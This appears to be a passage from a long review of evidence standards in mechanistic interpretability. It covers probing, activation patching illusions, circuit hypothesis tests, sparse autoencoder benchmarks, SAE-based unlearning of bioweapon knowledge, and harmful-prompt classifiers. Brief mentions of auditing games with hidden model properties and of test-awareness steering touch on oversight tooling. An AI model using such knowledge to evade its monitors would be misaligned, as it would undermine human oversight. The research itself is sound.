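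Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers are describing different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream, where the need for it is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, where interference between features would create too much noise. If that is right, neurons could be mostly free of superposition while a direction for harmful intent in the residual stream still overlaps with many others. Finding such neurons would then have little bearing on claims based on residual-stream probes and SAEs.

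### Tests that could decide between the explanations

Superposition and recursive generalization predict different things about the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Under superposition, the network packs unrelated concepts together for lack of room and could pair them in many equally good ways. If researchers retrained InceptionV1 from many random starting points, cats should therefore share a neuron with cars no more often than with other unrelated things. Under recursive generalization, the neuron comes to detect one by generalizing from the other, so the same pairing should recur more often, and images that link the two should excite the neuron at some stage of training. Researchers would need to specify those images before testing the neuron. They could also check whether neurons in later layers use its signal in the same way for a cat as for a car.

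Testing the 90% figure for language models requires a blinded comparison. Raters would judge neurons, SAE latents and random directions from the same layer, along with neurons from an untrained copy of the model, without knowing which was which. The researchers would define in advance what counts as one job and set the cut-off for weak activations, then repeat the ratings on a different body of text. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of Cammarata's claim.

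## What changing an activation does and does not show

Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and universities agree that intervening on a model gives stronger evidence than observing it, but they disagree about what a successful intervention shows. In Anthropic's case studies, a predicted effect on the output counts as support for a proposed mechanism. For Google DeepMind's team, a successful prediction or a useful result can be enough to establish a claim, while academic researchers have more often asked what else could have produced the same effect.

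### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes find in its activations. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions the probe relied on from BERT's activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a linear probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from the edited activations. If it used the property, its accuracy should fall.

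Deleting any directions might damage the model, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
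| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which would be correct about 59% of the time, yet BERT did no worse after that information was deleted. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting a property hurt BERT's performance.

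The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the drop from 94% to 7% suggests. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves little information of any kind, and deleting random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. When BERT had to guess hidden words instead, its accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of deletion.

The evidence for part of speech is better because deleting it reduced accuracy where one would expect. English has few determiners, such as "the", but thousands of nouns, so knowing a hidden word's part of speech should help more in predicting determiners. Deleting part of speech cut BERT's accuracy on hidden determiners from 82% to 17%, while random deletion left it at 84%. Accuracy on hidden nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

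A finding of no effect is harder to interpret. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can rebuild some of what was removed. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6–13 points less accurate than usual. BERT may also have finished using phrase boundaries before the last layer, where the main experiment deleted them. In the hidden-word version, deleting them from middle layers did some harm.

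### A patch that opens an unused route

Researchers can also patch along a single direction, which gives an activation the value that another input has along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. If prompts A and B have activations a and b, and v is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B gives

b + (a · v − b · v)v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a model's activations along a direction can change the output exactly as predicted even when the model does not normally use that direction.

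An activation of two numbers is enough to see how. Suppose that the first number is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, but no later part of the model reads it. The second number is 0 for every real prompt. Later layers do read it, and the model would refuse if it were 1. Neither number plays any part in how the model normally decides to refuse. A researcher now patches from a harmful prompt (1, 0) into a harmless one (−1, 0) along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2:

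a · v − b · v = 1/√2 + 1/√2 = √2

patched activation = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

Patching along the diagonal makes the model refuse. The prompts differ in the first number, and the patch turns that difference into a change in the second. Patching along either axis alone would have had no effect. The diagonal also separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, so a probe would seem to confirm the finding.

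Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 Small. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model correctly continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced a circuit for this task and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They patched between sentences that gave the two names in opposite orders and measured the percentage by which this reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

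| Place | Trained direction | Same direction without the part that later components ignore | Whole activation | Answers changed by the trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% | 4.2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% | 74.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output in a normal run. Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is only weak evidence of what the MLP has learned. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks.

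### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended distributed alignment search, which several of them had developed. In their own runs, which gave nearly the same figures, intervening in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers and intervening in the MLP changed 4%. They considered 4% a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues thought the MLP intervention had a large effect for one component, because it shifted the model's preference by almost half and several components often share a signal.

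Wu and colleagues also argued that the test for the illusion can reject a correct direction. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated the illusion with a tiny network that turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x, so the third number carries the signal. Wu and colleagues took the direction of that third number, removed the part that does not affect the output, and patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The output rose to only 1.8, so the correct direction appeared to be an illusion.

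This calculation depends on the length of the vector that remains after the removal. Wu and colleagues used the shortened vector as it was, although Makelov and colleagues define patching with vectors of length 1. At length 1, the patch gives an output of 5 and the correct direction passes. But the illusory direction passes too, because the removal reduces both to the same vector. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction between the two directions is artificial in this network, because rotating the axes swaps their roles. Their case for GPT-2 relies on the random weights and the whole-layer patch.

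Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because a direction that changes the output is a fact about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that one version of this view is possible, in which the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel out and the patch separates them. They think this is unlikely because similar directions should exist in almost any MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part.

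Both groups can agree that the patch shows what the model can be made to do. Testing whether the model does it unaided requires a different experiment, such as suppressing a representation that is already active, as Anthropic did with "rabbit" in the poem study. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which carries all information between layers, and checking more than the final output.

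### Statistical tests for whole circuits

Interventions on a circuit raise similar doubts on a larger scale. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which researchers reject only if the data would be very unlikely under it.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it means |
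|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on an input | The circuit does not match the model |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Something outside the circuit also contributes |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection nearly always matters more than removing one from a random added path | The connection is unnecessary |
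| Sufficiency | The circuit matches the model better than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | The circuit is better than chance |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | The circuit matters more than chance |

In the equivalence, independence and minimality tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is perfect, so rejecting it is evidence against the circuit. Rejection is evidence for the circuit in the sufficiency and partial necessity tests, because their null hypothesis is that the circuit is poor.

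Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. Two came from models that researchers had built to contain a known circuit, and both passed all three strict tests. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, failed equivalence but passed independence and minimality. A circuit that completes variable names in Python documentation passed only minimality. The two circuits from GPT-2 Small failed all three tests. One was Kevin Wang and colleagues' circuit for names, and the other picks a later year to complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19".

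The GPT-2 circuits did much better on sufficiency. Both matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of its connections. All four discovered circuits also mattered more than random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the connections in the name circuit and 50% of those in the year circuit without making either less faithful to the model. These circuits contain much of what matters for the task, but they don't describe exactly how the model does it.

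Passing a strict test can be weak evidence for a claim, because a test with too little data may also fail to reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real flaw.

The way researchers remove a component also affects the result. When they replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone for both GPT-2 circuits, so the damage was not a sensible measure of importance. This did not happen when they set activations to zero. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that these two kinds of ablation gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

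### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or look separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

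The researchers ran every possible circuit in this network with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of each neuron in a circuit. The average circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

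Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's internal steps would. They found 159 perfect matches in total, including some for each algorithm. Successful interventions therefore did not establish which algorithm the network used or which neurons implemented it.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow these to a single explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to use the same parts for many tasks.

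Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. The usual criteria for circuits do not identify an explanation in this sense, because more than one explanation can meet them. It is therefore a mistake to find one circuit that produces a behaviour and call it the circuit that causes the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues list this mistake among common gaps between claims and evidence.

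The count of 85 overstates the problem in one respect. Running a circuit alone shows that it would be sufficient, but the real network runs all its neurons together. A stricter standard would also require explaining the neurons left out, which might eliminate many candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest this themselves and acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models.

Later studies have found similar ambiguity in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes structurally different circuits that carry out the same function in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some must give almost the same result, and small differences don't matter if the model's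 answer scores well above the other options. But *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found fewer alternative circuits when the model was confident.

The results also depend on whether a circuit is made of whole components or single neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits of whole components were consistent across examples of a task, but that circuits for different tasks contained largely the same MLPs. Circuits of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

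### Heads that failed to transfer

Researchers often combine several kinds of evidence to claim that a component has a particular role. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested how much such a combination shows about attention heads in three models with 7–8 billion parameters, using tasks that involved arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. Quirke checked whether ablating a head damaged the task, whether a probe could read the task from the head, and whether restoring the head's original activation repaired the damage. Quirke then moved the activation into a different prompt to see whether the computation moved with it.

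Clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B looked promising. Ablating five heads cut the probability of the right answer to about 15% of its normal value, a much larger effect than on any other kind of task. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. When Quirke then moved this head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt, the answer that addition would give became about 3.4 times as likely.

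The patch carried over general context from the other prompt, and nothing specific to addition. In the control, an activation from another subtraction prompt made the same answer about 3.8 times as likely. Without that control, the result would have looked like a successful transfer of "addition".

Quirke's table of representative results lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the other three tests and then underwent the transfer test. None passed it. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 items per task.

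The negative results may also be partly due to how demanding the test was. As a check, Quirke added a direction already known to convey a task. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. The head experiments also tried to override a stated task, so a head could contribute to addition without being able to make the model add when the prompt asked for subtraction. Quirke concludes only that the four kinds of evidence are separate and that components the study did not test might contain a portable representation of the task.

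### Whether papers state their assumptions

Each of these problems involves an assumption that an intervention relies on but cannot test by itself. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state such assumptions openly, as economists do when they make causal claims. Authors who use patching would have to state that they assume the circuit includes every relevant pathway, the patch does not activate a dormant one, and the chosen metric captures the behaviour. They would also have to test at least one assumption, or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false.

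To show the need for this, Lin and Liu examined ten papers. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as if it established the cause, and three more partly did. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

A larger audit covered 30 papers with two coders. Again, no paper had a section dedicated to its assumptions, and between 19 and 26 substituted a score for an argument about causes, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They could hardly have found a section on assumptions there, so the zero in 30 adds almost no evidence. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was also low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where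 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding scheme would have the same effect. They also describe Bricken and colleagues' latents as coming from GPT-2, when they came from a one-layer model. The proposal needs little support from these counts, since the patching illusion already shows how an unstated assumption can fail.

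### When a partial account is enough

Google DeepMind's team would not require most projects to find a unique or complete mechanism, and Méloux and colleagues accept that this can be reasonable. If an explanation lets people predict and control what a model does, a second explanation that does the same may not undermine the first. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. Wu and colleagues similarly defended distributed alignment search, arguing that its explanations remain useful for prediction and control.

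Whether a direction or circuit has to be unique depends on what someone wants to do with it. Anthropic's steering experiment on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 found several directions that worked, and this did not weaken the result because the experiment did not depend on there being only one. Uniqueness matters more when someone disables a circuit to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb, because the model could still explain it if it had a second circuit for the same behaviour.

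Prediction is unreliable when explanations agree on the tested inputs but differ on others. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. An auditor who received only one of them would not know which of its predictions depended on the analyst's choices. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that the pragmatic approach cannot avoid the question of identifiability. Its proxy tasks and stress tests still have to rule out explanations until the differences between those that remain don't matter in practice.

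## Whether failure on a task counts against a claim

Google DeepMind's team judges methods by how they do on tasks, but a failure on a task can mean several things. Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent, as in the team's own experiment. A researcher might conclude that:

- SAEs are not useful for this task;
- the SAE's latents are not the features that the model itself uses; or
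- the model has no feature for harmful intent.

Only the conclusion about usefulness follows directly from the score. A researcher who draws a conclusion about the latents also has to assume that a classifier built on the model's own features would have won. A researcher who concludes that the model lacks the feature has to assume that the SAE would have found it if it existed.

Google DeepMind also considered other groups' results when it cut back its SAE research. Smith and colleagues gave little weight to one success, stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), because an SAE could probably capture such a simple concept easily. The negative results on probing, steering and unlearning cover many more concepts, and some of their details are more informative about the latents than the overall scores.

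### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets of texts labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. As baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, from logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) to small neural networks.

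Anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the one with the best test score will sometimes beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on separate validation data and recorded its test score. They did this once with only the baselines to choose from and once with SAE probes added. The gain from SAEs is the second test score minus the first, and it can be negative. For example, if an SAE probe scores 0.92 in validation and 0.88 on the test, and the best baseline scores 0.91 and 0.90, the practitioner would choose the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test than with the baseline.

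With plenty of data and balanced classes, this rule selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had not expected SAEs to help much here, so they tried four harder conditions, in which a probe might benefit from starting with meaningful concepts:

- **Scarce data:** as few as two training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** between 5% and 95% of examples in the positive class.
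- **Noisy labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- **Covariate shift:** test texts that differ from the training texts, for example because the researchers translated them or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

Validation data is misleading when labels are noisy or the texts change, so in those two conditions the team compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise. On the eight datasets with changed texts, they often did worse than logistic regression.

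One of these failures involved a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms", which detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, the score fell to 0.64. The team tried the phrase in other languages and found that the latent responded most to English and not at all to French, so it does not represent living rooms in general. The low score could mean that the model has a general feature that the SAE failed to isolate, or that the model handles the phrase separately in each language at this layer.

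SAEs did better at first when the researchers used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, instead of its activation at the last token. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The baselines, however, could still see only the last token. The team then added a probe that learns which tokens to use:

score = Σₜ wₜ(xₜ · v)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and v is the direction the probe detects. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and are largest for tokens whose activations match a second learned direction. With this baseline included, the SAE share fell to 8.7%.

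Another latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences that were labelled as correct in a standard dataset. Logistic regression could find such sentences too. On sentences that a panel of three language models classified as mislabelled, the latent did considerably better than logistic regression. But the two were about equally accurate across all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

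The study is strong evidence against using these SAEs as classifiers when labelled data is available. It is weaker evidence about what the latents represent. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They also ran all the main tests at the layer where the baselines did best, but a few latents might capture a concept more easily at another layer.

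### Finding a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model to include them in its answers. It tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer from the automatic labels of Google DeepMind's SAEs. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it and misleading texts that used a related word in a different sense.

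For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer with a zero in any category scores 0, so a model can't do well just by repeating the concept.

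| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

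The SAE scored poorly at detection mostly because of its labels. When Wu and colleagues chose a latent using the training examples instead of the automatic labels, they closed about 90% of the gap to the linear probe, so the dictionary usually contained a latent that could detect the concept. This doesn't prove that the model uses the latent, because a large dictionary may contain a match by chance, and a classifier that only counted words did almost as well without using the model's internals.

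The steering results are an even poorer guide to what the model represents. The linear probe was among the best detectors, but it steered worse than the SAE. The probe detected the concepts in the model's activations, so its steering result doesn't show that the model lacked them. Single directions trained for both detection and steering steered more than three times as well as the SAE latents.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) showed that better labels can also improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to tags that people had given Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. For several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. The scores are not directly comparable with LoRA's, because the concepts were different and prompting also scored higher on them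 than on those in *AxBench*.

The researchers' own experiment provides a better comparison. Judged only by whether the concept appeared in the answer, steering with the selected latents came close to prompting, while steering with latents under their original automatic labels was far behind. The procedure also filtered latents by their effect on the model's output, but skipping that step made only a modest difference. Latents chosen by what activates them therefore often had the expected effect. The researchers kept only the best matches, however, so the result shows that such latents exist without showing that they are typical.

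### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning means making a model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from two small Gemma models. They picked latents that fired often on text related to bioweapons and rarely on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these latents fired, they set it to a fixed negative value, which it could never take on its own. To exclude lucky guesses, they tested only on multiple-choice questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

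They compared the SAE method with RMU, which fine-tunes a model to disrupt its activations on dangerous text. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAE method could remove about as much knowledge as RMU, but it did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography. It appeared to do less damage than RMU on ordinary web text.

A few months later, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) nearly reversed the result by using the latents differently. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, they used biology latents only as triggers. When one fired, they changed a single latent whose label mentioned refusal. This lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while RMU lowered it to 31.5%. But it also lowered accuracy on general questions from 57.1% to 53.5%, whereas RMU did not lower it.

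The researchers combined these results by multiplying the share of above-chance accuracy kept on general questions by the share lost on dangerous ones:

SAE: 0.880 × 0.935 = 0.823

RMU: 1 × 0.807 = 0.807

The SAE method wins by this measure, but it would lose if the measure gave more weight to general knowledge. So even a conclusion about usefulness depends on how researchers apply the latents and weigh side effects.

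Farrell and colleagues' own checks are more informative about the latents than the comparison with RMU. One latent responded to text about evolution and mutation, and fired on the correct answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting it to zero left the model more than 99% confident in the correct answer, while setting it to around −20 made the model just as confident in a wrong one. If the model had depended on this latent for the answer, setting it to zero should have lowered that confidence, unless other parts of the network compensated.

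The team also tried pushing the activations in random directions, instead of the latents' own, when the latents fired. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge, so the latents' directions mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well, so successful unlearning in that model is not evidence that the latents' directions represent biology.

### Anthropic's slight advantage

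In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported preliminary results more favorable to SAEs in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about bioweapons. On synthetic test sets, SAE classifiers that used each latent's highest activation over the prompt matched or slightly beat classifiers trained on raw activations. On their "human" dataset, raw activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE's clearest advantage was on prompts translated into languages such as Korean or encoded in base64, where its AUROC was 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations.

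Smith and colleagues suggested that their result differed from Anthropic's because of where the relevant information is in the prompt. In Anthropic's task, signs of dangerous biology may be scattered through the prompt, and pooling can pick them up. In Google DeepMind's task, information about harmful intent seemed to collect at the token that ends the user's turn. A probe that read only that token did about as well as one that pooled over the whole prompt, which supports the explanation for Google DeepMind's task but doesn't test it on Anthropic's.

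The baseline may also have been too weak. Bricken and colleagues pooled the raw activations the same way as the SAE's latents, by taking the maximum of each number separately. This makes sense for a latent, whose maximum is the strongest sign of one concept, but a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this pooling worked poorly on raw activations. When they used a learned weighting instead, more than half of the SAE's apparent wins disappeared. They could not test the weighting on Anthropic's data because they did not have access to that data.

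Even if classifiers trained on SAE latents had clearly outperformed those trained on raw activations, that would not have shown that the latents were the model's own features. Anthropic's team also trained a classifier on only the part of each activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and it performed about as well as the other two kinds. A classifier can therefore succeed without using the latents themselves, though the team suspected that traces of every latent remained in the reconstruction error.

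### Concepts that nobody thought to label

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of these results and still deny that they discredit the method. *Position* points out that detection, steering and unlearning all start from a concept that researchers have already chosen. If they have labelled examples of that concept, they can train a probe to look for it directly, while an SAE discards some of the information. In discovery, researchers don't yet know the concept, so they have no labels to train a probe on.

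The main evidence comes from work by Movva and colleagues on questions such as why some news headlines attract more readers. They trained an SAE on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent whole texts) and selected the latents that best predicted the outcome. A language model then described each latent, and each description became a hypothesis. According to *Position*, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, using topic models, or skipping the SAE and selecting from the raw embeddings. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful. The study meets Google DeepMind's demand for a measurable task with baselines.

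Researchers have used the same approach to compare models and examine training data. In one case, they used latents to find that a larger OLMo 2 model was better than a smaller one at using archaic spellings in historical texts. In another, they used latents to find that people whose judgments helped to train language models had often preferred toxic answers.

Errors also matter less in discovery. A latent that misses half the cases makes a poor detector, but it may still suggest a correct hypothesis. Once researchers have put the concept into words, they can label the data directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE.

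In Anthropic's classifier study, one latent fired on requests for academic formatting, which happened to be common in the harmless training prompts. Bricken and colleagues wrote three such requests and added them to 300 harmful prompts. Both the SAE classifier and the one that used raw activations then judged almost all the prompts harmless. Phrases derived from individual numbers in the raw activations, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", were far less effective. The latents had exposed a weakness in a classifier that didn't use them, though Kantamneni and colleagues' later method of searching text with a linear probe would have been a stronger baseline.

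These successes are better evidence that SAEs are useful tools than that they reveal what happens inside a language model. A correct hypothesis about headlines is about headlines and readers, and would be just as useful if no model used the latent that suggested it. Korznikov and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest repeating the search with an SAE whose directions are partly random, as a further control. If that SAE produced equally good hypotheses, the benefit would come from having many varied directions to choose from, not from having found the directions the model uses.

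In the discussion of Google DeepMind's post, one participant compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which group data in useful ways without finding uniquely correct groups. The participant thought SAEs could help generate hypotheses, but was unsure whether they did so better than methods that need no access to a model's internals. Researchers can test this more directly with auditing games, in which some look for a property that others have hidden in a model.

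Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems. Marks saw more value in cases where people know what worries them but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a classifier might use gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. Marks and colleagues removed latents that looked related to gender, without using examples labelled by gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well, so Marks became less confident that the method would work on harder cases.

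Marks therefore thinks that letting people choose which latents a probe may use would be a fairer test. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, using a language model to rank the latents by relevance. On two datasets with changed texts, dropping the less relevant latents raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen when the texts were changed.

### What would count against the latents or the feature

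The evidence supports the limited conclusion that current SAEs seldom detect a concept better than simpler methods when people already know the concept and have labelled examples. This concerns usefulness and does not show that the latents are not the model's own features. To show that, researchers need a test whose correct answer depends on the model rather than on how people label the data.

Another commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that the model might have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", that almost always matches what the labellers call harmful. A latent could capture that concept perfectly and still predict the labels less accurately than a probe trained on them. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. A probe trained on past refusals would still have an advantage, so researchers would also need to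 intervene on the model. If ablating the latents changed refusals no more than ablating other directions that predicted refusals equally well, that would count against the latents.

Researchers can also use models whose features they know. Kantamneni and colleagues recommend models trained on board games, where researchers can check results against the position on the board. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs missed most of them. To the extent that this data resembles real activations, that result is more direct evidence against the latents than a loss on any benchmark.

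None of these results shows that a model lacks a feature for harmful intent. Google DeepMind's linear probe worked on unfamiliar prompts, which shows that the model contains the information in a simple form, although the probe might combine many narrower concepts. To argue that there is no general feature, researchers would need evidence for narrower ones, such as finding separate directions for violence, fraud and weapons that each affect refusals only for their own kind of request, and no shared direction that affects all three. Searching with one SAE would not be enough, since latents for refusal were missing from SAEs trained on general text but appeared in SAEs trained on chats.

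## Tests on models whose hidden property is known

Researchers can get around the lack of ground truth by building a model with a known property and checking whether a method finds it. Such a test can meet all three standards. Researchers can intervene on the model to check the method's answer, compare the method with simpler ones on the same task, and run it on a model without the property as a control. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs in a similar way, using artificial features. Other researchers have built a known property into a whole network.

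### Networks compiled from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Researchers usually work in the opposite direction, starting with a trained network and trying to work out what program it runs. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation on single tokens becomes an MLP, and one that combines information from several tokens becomes an attention head. Tracr gives each variable in the program directions in the residual stream that no other variable uses.

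One program, compiled into a network, calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The network has 14 numbers for each token, and 12 of them encode the input. An MLP sets another number to 1 if the current letter is "x" and to 0 otherwise. An attention head averages these values over the string so far and writes the result to the last number. For "xacx", the MLP writes 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the average at the end is 0.5. Researchers know what each component does, so they can tell whether a method has named the wrong component or missed one.

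Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that these networks may not be realistic, since nothing in training makes a network keep its variables so separate. They therefore trained a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while keeping the other weights fixed. The compressed networks dropped features that the program didn't need and stored less important ones in superposition.

### A benchmark for circuits and variables

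*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), mostly uses ordinary trained models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Its four tasks are completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Researchers had already studied the first two extensively, so Mueller and colleagues added the others to check that methods had not become specialised to familiar tasks. They also keep one test set private.

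In one track, methods compete to find circuits. Everything outside a proposed circuit takes its activations from an altered prompt, and the score is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

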